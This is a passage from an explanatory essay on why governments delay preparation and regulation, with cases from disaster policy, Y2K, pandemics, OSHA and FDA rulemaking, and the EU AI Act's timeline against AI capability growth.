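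Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers, and not when it paid for clearing debris, which benefits everyone nearby. Voters may therefore have been rewarding payments to themselves, whatever the payments were for. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward a grant for strengthening their roofs as much as a cheque for replacing them.

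There is limited evidence that visible preparation can win votes. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of up to a million dollars to plan with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote share changed by 1.9 per cent more in their favour in those communities than elsewhere. But the agency had chosen the communities, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

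### What voters want, and what legislators think they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that Healy and Malhotra had drawn conclusions about preferences from electoral returns. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also wanted prevention put first.

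To test whether these opinions would change when people read opposing arguments, Gilens and colleagues gave people nine reasons for favouring prevention and ten for favouring relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had read both cases. Support for putting relief first fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

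The researchers also asked people to judge an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, and in others the governor had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's prospects 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

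This result is almost the opposite of what happened in real elections, most likely because every respondent knew what the governor had done. It is also easy to accept a tax in a survey, where no one has to pay it. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for cases where voters had to commit real money, and found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with about 75 per cent of all referendums put on the ballot this way. The sample is small, and legislatures tend to hold referendums they expect to win, but the result is hard to explain if the public cares only about relief.

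Support looked weaker in an earlier survey. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars between disaster preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 million to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpreted this as limited public support, while Gilens and colleagues cite the same number as evidence of strong support. The second reading seems more reasonable, because preparedness received only about 6 per cent of combined preparedness and relief spending in Healy and Malhotra's data, about an eighth of the share the median respondent chose.

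Contrary to a common belief, Bechtel and Mannino also found no consistent relationship between living through a disaster and support for preparation, whether they relied on what respondents reported or matched respondents' counties to records of damage and injuries. Facts about prevention did increase support, but only modestly considering how strong the information was. Some respondents read that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from 100 billion dollars to 7 billion. They gave about 49 million dollars to preparedness, while others gave 44 million. In another experiment, reducing the price of a flood dam from 14 million dollars to 2 million raised support for it by about 5 points on a 100-point scale.

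Legislators appear to underrate public support for preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and reported being less responsive to voters on preparedness. According to Gilens and colleagues, people who learned what their state was spending thought, on average, that it should spend about six times as much on both, though they didn't have to choose between the two, which makes it easier to give large numbers.

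Together, these studies suggest that leaders delay preparation more because they misjudge voters than because voters are indifferent. Election results do show that a legislator is right to expect no votes for a levee that nobody has heard about. The mistake is to assume that voters wouldn't care if they did hear, and so never to tell them. Publicity can influence officials too. In an experiment that Gilens and colleagues describe, local officials who learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure became more willing to support repairs that needed a large tax increase.

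In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the three researchers, said that officials are unlikely to face a backlash if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of what it will prevent. Support from both parties is hard to get. The surveys also can't show how much leaders hold back because a successor might undo their work, so evidence of that has to come from cases.

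### When governments do invest ahead

Elected governments sometimes do accept costs now for the sake of later benefits. The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied when they do so. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, compared pension reforms in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, where a government could either raise contributions early or leave the shortfall to later taxpayers. Jonathan Boston, a scholar of public policy, summarises his answer as three conditions:

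- Policymakers have some electoral safety, so that they can survive the anger of people who have to pay.
- They expect the long-term returns to be large.
- Their institutions give them the capacity to impose the cost, which depends on what other options the groups who would pay have. A group that can block a reform, or pass its cost to somebody else, has little reason to accept paying early.

Politicians who fear that preparation will lose them votes may sometimes be right. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, by Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, reports that members of the US Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation after a hurricane hit their districts. The change was mainly among members with safe seats, and it was associated with a loss of votes at later elections. Climate policy divides Americans by party far more than flood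 defences do, however, so the same penalty may not apply to other kinds of preparation.

The pension cases also show why governments often wait. Jacobs describes the 1977 and 1983 American reforms as "investment as last resort". In 1983, when the main pension fund was within months of being unable to pay full benefits, Congress brought forward tax increases and raised the future retirement age. Canada acted with more time to spare. Its 1998 reform raised contributions in steps from about 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent, and a new board invested the surplus. A federal government that wants to change the scheme needs the agreement of at least two-thirds of the provinces, containing two-thirds of the population, so a later government cannot easily undo the reform alone.

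Pensions are well suited to early action because actuaries know roughly how many people will reach 65 in twenty years, and everyone who contributes expects to draw a pension. A government preparing for a flood doesn't know when it will come, and one preparing for a new technology may not know what harm to expect, so Jacobs's condition about expected returns is much harder to meet in these cases.

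### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits to save memory. A program that recorded 1999 as "99" would read "00" as 1900, and might then miscalculate interest, reject a valid card or delete a current record because it looked a century old. Specialists knew about the problem long before 2000, but most organisations left the repairs until the second half of the 1990s, and President Clinton didn't appoint a national coordinator until February 1998.

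After that, governments and companies prepared on a huge scale. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about 100 billion dollars in all. Engineers searched old code for dates, corrected it, and tested it by setting the clocks forward. In 1998 Congress passed a law that gave companies protection from some lawsuits if they shared information about their repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

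Critics of the Y2K repair effort had a serious argument. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, yet they also had few failures. That comparison is the closest available evidence of what would have happened without the work. Defenders replied that the countries that started late relied less on old custom-built software and could use repairs that others had already worked out and paid for. Some of the errors were certainly real. A computer in Sheffield that nobody had properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and the hospital laboratory sent 154 of them incorrect assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome.

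Both sides are probably partly right. Engineers found and corrected real faults in payroll, banking and billing systems that would otherwise have failed in some way. But the good results in countries that did little suggest that some of the effort elsewhere, particularly checking chips in ordinary equipment, was unnecessary. Nobody can work out how much, which makes prevention hard to reward.

The episode only partly fits the mechanism. Owners put off the work for decades, as expected, but most stopped delaying in the late 1990s, when short-sighted leaders should have continued. The deadline was public and fixed, and it fell before the end of Clinton's second term. A company that ignored the problem would also suffer from its own broken systems. Two of the usual obstacles were therefore missing, because the people who paid for the work stood to benefit from it and would still be in charge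 when they did. The third obstacle remained, because success was invisible. The effort was ridiculed afterwards, which might make the next one harder to fund. Powerful new technologies also rarely come with a known date on which they will start to do harm.

### Pandemics before and after 2020

Leaders have prepared for pandemics even though no one knows when the next one will come. In November 2005, after human deaths from bird flu in Asia, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion for vaccines, antiviral drugs and planning, and Congress provided most of it. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, compiled by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked the United States first of 195 countries for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. Both then had far more deaths per person from Covid-19 than many countries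 ranked below them.

One weakness was that the United States did not fully maintain its preparations. During the 2009 swine-flu pandemic, it distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, from its national stockpile. Neither the Obama administration nor the first Trump administration replaced most of them before 2020. Barack Obama set up a White House directorate for global health security after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, but Donald Trump's national security adviser merged it into other offices in 2018. Former officials still disagree about how much the merger mattered, since some of the staff and duties remained.

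Successors have also let preparation for natural disasters lapse. Healy and Malhotra report that the next administration cancelled Project Impact, a disaster preparedness programme, in 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme was credited with limiting the earthquake's damage. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a larger system of levees. It moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina arrived in 2005.

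Short-termism can't explain everything that went wrong in Britain's preparation for Covid-19. Officials wrote the country's pandemic strategy in 2011 for influenza, and in July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Ministers who cared more about the future might have bought more of the same unsuitable supplies.

Preparation can outlast the leaders who began it, as it did in South Korea. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government. The country then changed its rules so that regulators could quickly approve new tests in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than twenty known cases. By then a president from a different party had taken office and kept the new system. It probably helped that the MERS outbreak was recent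 and the reform cost little to maintain.

Covid-19 was a far larger shock and should have removed any doubt about the value of preparing. In Gilens and colleagues' survey, even the groups least favourable to government spending mostly agreed that Washington should have spent more on pandemic preparation beforehand. Support for spending more on disaster prevention in general fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, but people still strongly preferred prevention to relief. But when President Biden asked for 88 billion dollars over five years for pandemic preparedness in 2022, Congress didn't provide it. Voters' indifference is a poor explanation. Members may have misjudged the voters, grown tired of the subject after passing several enormous relief bills, or objected to the price.

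A legislature can require an office to exist, but it has much more trouble making a president use it. In December 2022 Congress created a new White House pandemic office by statute, to stop future presidents from abolishing it or merging it into something else. In 2025 the second Trump administration left the office largely unstaffed.

Other countries made some progress. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, which had announced that it was leaving the organization. But they left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous microbes, and the vaccines developed from them, to a later annex, and countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled the annex.

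### An office for future generations

Some reformers want an official whose job is to speak for people who can't vote yet. Wales has the best-known example. A 2015 act requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and to prevent problems from occurring or getting worse. The act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years and can advise public bodies, review their work and make recommendations. The commissioner can't veto anything, but a body that rejects a recommendation has to publish its reasons.

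Supporters often cite the Welsh government's plan for an M4 relief road near Newport, which would have cost about 1.4 billion pounds. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued against it. In June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. This suggests that the commissioner had some influence, but Drakeford gave two reasons, the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, and either might have persuaded him without a commissioner.

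Evidence from across the public sector is less encouraging. In 2025 the Auditor General for Wales, who must examine how public bodies apply the act, found good individual examples but concluded that the act was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. Pandemic preparedness is a harder test, because prevention is one of the act's central duties. The act had been in force for almost four years when Covid-19 arrived, but the Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism of the United Kingdom's planning applied to all four nations, including Wales.

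The Welsh commissioner seems useful against one cause of delay. Public reports make prevention, and the lack of it, more visible to voters, and a seven-year term keeps the office from changing hands with every election. But the commissioner does much less to bind a government determined to ignore the office. Israel created a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001, and when its first commissioner's term ended in 2006, the Knesset didn't appoint another. Hungary reduced its commissioner to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. The Welsh parliament could abolish its commissioner by an ordinary vote, whereas a Canadian government that wanted to cut pension contributions would first need the agreement of most of the provinces.

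## How long institutions take to decide

A leader who wants to act still needs an institution that can decide what to do. Legislators can vote in an afternoon, so most of the time a decision takes comes before and after the vote.

### From a warning to an inspection

A new rule usually goes through seven stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Someone notices the harm and connects it with its cause. This can take decades if the harm is a cancer, or if nobody collects the figures.
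2. The problem reaches the agenda. A minister or committee chair can push only a few matters at once, so a new one has to displace an old one.
3. Officials draft a rule. They need to know the industry well enough to write duties that engineers can carry out, and companies hold much of that knowledge.
4. Everyone with a veto bargains. The time this takes depends on how many vetoes there are and how far apart their holders stand.
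5. The legislature or agency adopts the rule. Session dates and elections limit when it can do so, and in the United States opponents can then ask a court to overturn it.
6. The regulator hires staff, competing for specialists with companies that pay more. If it can't fill its posts, it may let companies do some of the checking, as the US aviation authorities did with aircraft certification.
7. Inspectors enforce the rule. They have to gather evidence, hear the company's answer and win any appeal.

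Extra money helps with drafting, staffing and enforcement, but it does little for setting the agenda, which depends on the attention of a few senior people, or for bargaining, which depends on the parties agreeing.

### Why attention comes in bursts

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner based a theory of policy change on the shortage of attention. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they observed that a government can handle many problems at once by giving each to a specialised committee or bureau, but that its leaders take up large questions roughly one at a time. Specialists can make small adjustments on their own, but a large change needs the leaders, who ignore most warnings until one becomes too strong to dismiss. The leaders then make up for the delay with a single large change, which sometimes goes too far.

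Suppose a legislature is responsible for twenty problems, each of which gets worse by one unit a year, and has time for one major reform a year. If it takes the problems in turn, each law stays the same for twenty years and then has to change by twenty units at once. A legislature with unlimited attention would change every law by one unit every year. Both make the same amount of change overall, but only the first leaves people with laws that are up to twenty units out of date.

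Jones and Baumgartner tested the theory on budgets. If officials weighed many independent signals and responded in proportion, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve. But in US federal spending since the Second World War, most programmes' budgets hardly change in a given year, a few change enormously, and moderate changes are scarcer than in a bell curve. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found the same pattern in other democracies. Earlier work by Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) found that the bursts of change were more extreme in budgets, which many people have to approve, than in election results or news coverage.

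The theory predicts the pattern of policy change but is little help in predicting its timing. A regulator can't use it to work out whether a new technology will reach the agenda next year or in fifteen years. Some bursts of change also have outside causes, as when a war raises defence spending, which would happen even under a very attentive government. But attention often follows a conspicuous event and soon fades, so there is a good case for having a draft policy ready beforehand.

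### Eight years for a safety rule

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010 (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012). OSHA took an average of 93 months, nearly eight years, from publicly starting work on a standard to publishing the final version. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest took 19 years.

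On average, 54 of those months passed before OSHA published a proposal. Its staff had to show that the hazard posed a significant risk, and that every affected industry could control it with available technology and at a cost it could bear. They usually collected the evidence by visiting workplaces, but only where the employer agreed. A survey of employers took at least a year to design and get approved by the White House budget office. Consulting a panel of small businesses, when the law required one, added about eight months.

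One of the slower standards requires employers to fit devices that stop anyone from switching on a machine while someone is cleaning or repairing it. OSHA started work on it in January 1977 and finished in September 1989. The agency later credited the standard with a 55 per cent fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. Even if OSHA overstated the effect, some workers probably died because the standard took twelve years to finish.

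Careful analysis accounts for only part of the time OSHA takes to issue a standard. The agency's heads typically serve for about three years, so two or three of them oversee an average standard, and new heads tend to change the priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA decided to finish a standard on injuries from repetitive or awkward work. It assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, half its standards economists, and seven or eight lawyers, compared with a usual team of five people. Work on several other standards slowed, much as Jones and Baumgartner would expect, and Congress then cancelled the new standard.

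Deadlines seem to speed up decisions. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, while the others must have averaged about 100. But Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, and it presumably chose matters it considered urgent.

The quickest standard took 15 months and reset exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck it down because OSHA hadn't presented enough evidence on each substance. Of the 23 health standards GAO studied, only this one and the standard on repetitive work were overturned completely. OSHA had hurried both, so some of the slow work evidently helps a rule survive.

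OSHA also takes longer than its peers to approve a rule. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported GAO figures showing that the Transportation Department needed at most half as much time as OSHA, and the Environmental Protection Agency about two-thirds as much. GAO's witness told a Senate hearing that in some cases the auditors were "not able to tell why it takes OSHA so long", according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

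### Whether procedure causes the delay

American lawyers often blame slow regulation on "ossification". They argue, as does *Law Proofing the Future*, that Congress, presidents and courts have added so many requirements to rulemaking that agencies avoid it, leaving old rules in place and relying on informal guidance.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested statistically whether extra procedures delay federal rules. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered rules from 1983 to 2006 and mostly found no serious delay. Some procedures were associated with faster completion. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covered the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of widespread ossification. The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied that Interior was a poor test because few of its rules have large economic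 effects.

These findings conflict with GAO's less than they seem to. The 2010 study measured only the time from proposal to final rule, which would leave out more than half of the average time OSHA takes. Studies of finished rules also can't count the rules that agencies were deterred from starting. OSHA also faces requirements that many agencies don't, including a stricter test in court. However, GAO's figures don't show the steady slowdown that ossification would predict. OSHA took an average of 70 months per rule in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, although the requirements kept accumulating. Procedure probably does paralyse some agencies when they write important rules, but it doesn't work as a general explanation for slow government.

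### Faster decisions about drugs

An obvious remedy for slow institutions is a deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under deadlines since a 1992 law allowed it to charge drug companies fees in return for quicker reviews. No law forces the agency to meet them, but Congress has linked the renewal of the fees to how well it does so, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the fees covered about half of what the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, so it had a strong reason to meet its deadlines.

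*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examines whether deadlines affected the quality of the FDA's decisions. Of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, the FDA approved 97 in the last two months before a deadline. Of those 97, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

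The FDA rejected the finding. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told CTV News that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready". Officials also said they couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, one of them, Douglas Throckmorton, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the Harvard data, under a third of approvals came that close to the deadline.

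Carpenter conceded some of the errors and published new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports safety problems with 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved just before their deadlines, against 5 per cent of the 226 others. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the last-minute approvals had been as safe as the others, about 4 of them would have had problems, so the finding depends on roughly nine drugs. Carpenter admitted to having missed four or five black-box warnings, which is enough to matter with numbers this small, and said that the FDA had missed many too.

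The dispute continued for years. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the result was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected the data and allowed for other differences between drugs. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also worked with Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues on *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which found no significant difference in warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That result doesn't quite answer Carpenter, because the law funded more reviewers as well as setting deadlines. Drugs could have stayed as safe on average even if the most hurried decisions got worse.

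Better evidence comes from informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved during these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. A drug that is hard to assess might well take until a formal deadline to review, but there is less reason for such drugs to cluster before a holiday.

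Hurried decisions can be worse, although it is uncertain how much harm the FDA's official deadlines did. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or giving some of the drugs approved in busy periods a second review before they go on sale, either of which would keep most of the speed.

### The EU's AI Act

AI changed while legislators were still discussing the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for. A system that ranked job applicants, for example, was "high-risk", so its provider would have to test and document it. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

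| Event | Date | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | April 2021 | 0 |
| National governments agree their position | December 2022 | 19 |
| European Parliament agrees its position | June 2023 | 25 |
| Governments and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 31 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
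| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Most high-risk duties begin, after postponement | December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, after postponement | August 2028 | 87 |

National governments had begun discussing general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the release made them central to the negotiations. Parliament added duties for the models underlying such products. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules would hold back European companies, and Parliament and the governments settled the matter in three days of talks that December. The final act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply technical documentation, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

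The EU was still ahead of the US Congress, which had passed no comparable law. Only 31 of the 63 months were spent reaching a political agreement, and formal approval took another eight. The remaining 24 were a deliberate delay so that companies could prepare and the Commission could find staff and write guidance. That delay proved too short for the high-risk duties, which legislators postponed because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready.

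The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would employ more than 140 people, and later reported more than 125. Those totals include people who fund research and promote the use of AI. Two of the office's five original units dealt mainly with regulation and safety.

In those 63 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles nine times and grows 512-fold. One that doubles every four months doubles nearly sixteen times and grows about 55,000-fold. Both are estimated rates of AI progress. METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates are nearer four.

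The 512-fold increase on METR's measure while the EU was deciding doesn't mean that AI became 512 times more dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program can check the answer, and a system that succeeds half the time may be useless for a job where mistakes have serious consequences. Risk also depends on who can use a system and why, what safeguards its developer has added, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Nor does risk necessarily rise smoothly with capability. Many doublings might make no difference to some danger until the next one lets a system complete a harmful project from start to finish.

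A rule can also stay relevant through many doublings. A duty to test a model and report serious accidents applies equally well to a model that is 500 times more capable. But the evidence that legislators used, such as a list of dangerous uses drawn up in 2021, may go out of date as the doublings continue.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a much greater acceleration than this, with every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. People would walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of the actual thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have about 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different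 and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if history sped up tenfold, human decision-making would not keep pace, because people would still need time to think, learn and talk to each other, and institutions would still keep to fixed schedules. They compare this to a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. One of their examples is the FDA's meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine in the United States, which took place almost a month after the trial results. The agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

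They think a real acceleration of this kind is likely. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year, as computers multiply and models become cheaper to run. Once AI does as much research as people, total research effort would grow at closer to the AI rate. They expect fields such as mathematics to speed up more than drug development, which has to wait for trials.

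The forecast may be wrong, but their point about decisions holds as long as hard questions arrive faster than institutions can settle them. An institution that can settle 10 hard questions a year well can cope when 8 arrive. If 80 arrive and the institution has become three times as productive, it settles 30 and leaves 50 unanswered or badly answered. The size of the problem depends on how many inventions need a government decision. Many on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list, such as transistor radios, spread without much need for one. A smaller number, including biological weapons, would account for most of the danger, and an institution that could identify these early would have far fewer questions to settle.

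### Emergencies and artificial help

Governments can move very fast in an emergency. On 9 March 1933, during a run on the banks, the US Congress received and passed a bill allowing the government to decide which banks could reopen, and President Roosevelt signed it that evening. On 22 May 1940, as German forces advanced through France, the British Parliament took one afternoon to give the government sweeping power over people and property. Both legislatures saved time by giving broad power to a few people and leaving the details for later.

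Letting a few people decide quickly in an emergency works well only if they choose well. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed the order under which the US Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes, for which Congress apologised in 1988. Governments also act faster in an emergency by diverting attention from everything else. They can do this for one crisis but not for several at once, which a century of change compressed into a much shorter period might bring.

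Emergency powers can fail in ordinary government too. OSHA may issue a temporary standard without the usual steps if workers face grave danger, but it must replace it within six months. According to GAO, OSHA used this power nine times between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five of the nine standards. In 1983 OSHA tried to use it to reduce exposure to asbestos, and estimated that six months of lower exposure would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain, and OSHA issued no more emergency standards in the period GAO studied.

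AI might speed up government as well as technology. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, describes bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale", and argues that AI could improve each of those functions. The economist James Broughel disagrees, arguing in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that officials' incentives limit government more than their ability to handle information does. If an agency has already chosen a policy for political reasons, AI will help it write a better-looking justification.

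Broughel also thinks AI could make the information that agencies receive less reliable. US agencies have to invite public comments on proposed rules, and a detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it usually came from someone with something at stake. Now anyone can produce one with AI. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fabricated. Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check what agencies do, though he accepts that legal reform is probably necessary too.

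There are signs of both effects. The US government's April 2026 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, about half of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, Luukas Ilves, the Estonian government's former chief information officer, predicts that AI agents could cut routine approvals from months to minutes. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks.

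OSHA's figures suggest roughly how much time AI could save on a hard rule. If AI halved the 54 months before a proposal, the average standard would still take 66 months. If it eliminated them, 39 months would remain, much of that spent on hearings, comments and review. A legislature could shorten those steps by letting AI systems make more of the judgements that officials make now. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that automating official discretion could help make the state too powerful, but also that a state could lose its authority if its citizens and companies had better AI than it did.

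### Ways to decide sooner

Institutions can act fastest by applying a law that already exists. *Law Proofing the Future* relies on this when it argues that general laws on fraud and injury can deal with new technologies. OSHA enforces a general law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised dangers. It used that law against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 holiday shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008, when no standard on crowds existed. But OSHA has to prove that the industry already recognises the danger, and it told GAO that this is often impossible when a hazard is just emerging. General law is therefore weakest when a technology is new and no specific rules cover it.

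Soft law can be quick because it doesn't need a legislature. Companies sometimes act without even a written code. After investigators linked diacetyl, a butter flavouring, to severe lung disease in microwave-popcorn factories, manufacturers improved ventilation and reduced or stopped their use of it. Years later, OSHA still hadn't proposed a standard. The harm in that case was clear and the fixes were fairly simple. But when safety measures would make a company fall behind in a race, following a voluntary code means giving up the position it is competing for. Gutierrez and Marchant (2021) collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI, and only about three in ten mentioned any means of enforcement.

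Soft law seems to work better with a statute behind it. Independent experts took about nine months to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which they published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed at least part of it, although Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but developers have to meet their duties under the AI Act either way, and the code gives them a convenient way to show that they do. The code therefore depended on an act that had already taken legislators several years.

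There is also a danger that voluntary standards turned into law quickly will be hard to change later. In 1970 Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt existing industry standards without hearings or comments, and the new agency had hundreds of requirements almost at once. Four decades later most of them hadn't changed, because revising one meant going through the full procedure.

With a preset trigger, legislators or regulators decide at a calmer time what will happen if a measurement passes a set level, so nobody has to call a meeting when it does. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They did so four times in March 2020, with no debate about whether that day's panic was bad enough to justify stopping.

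A trigger works only as well as the measurement it uses. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations in August 2024 would need about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ two years later, so developers could train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act, which helps if someone notices that it needs changing. Congress had provided no such way to adjust its 1990 ozone scale when the standard behind it changed. A trigger based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer, but regulators would first have to agree on the tests.

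Standing expert bodies save time because they already know the subject. American mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year, and officials at their agency told GAO that these visits keep its knowledge up to date. OSHA, which is responsible for more than 8 million workplaces, often has to learn about an industry from the beginning.

Congress once had a body like this for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 under a board split equally between the parties. The office wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, and by the 1990s it cost a little over 20 million dollars a year. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself, stopped paying for it. Critics said that its work duplicated that of other agencies and that its reports, which often took more than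 a year, came too late to inform the relevant votes. Some conservatives also thought it was biased, particularly after it published doubts about President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space.

The office's closure deprived Congress of most of its own technical advisers in the year the web began to reach the public. It's hard to say how much this affected legislation, because the House cut its committee staff by about a third at the same time. GAO gradually took over some of the work and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The office could only advise, so it could shorten the drafting of a law but not the wait for a place on the agenda or the bargaining that followed.

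An expert body with the power to decide can avoid those waits. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee normally meets eight times a year and sets interest rates at each meeting without asking Parliament. Parliament can delegate this decision because the government sets an inflation target and statisticians measure inflation every month. A new technology usually has no agreed target, and the measurements may not exist until people are already using it.

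## Why waiting for evidence can make control harder

A government that can decide quickly may still not know what to decide. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this was usually the case with new technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow." Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation often cite this dilemma but rarely engage deeply with his arguments.

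The Collingridge dilemma would remain even if legislatures overcame the pacing problem, because passing laws faster doesn't reveal harms any sooner.

### Too little knowledge, then too little power

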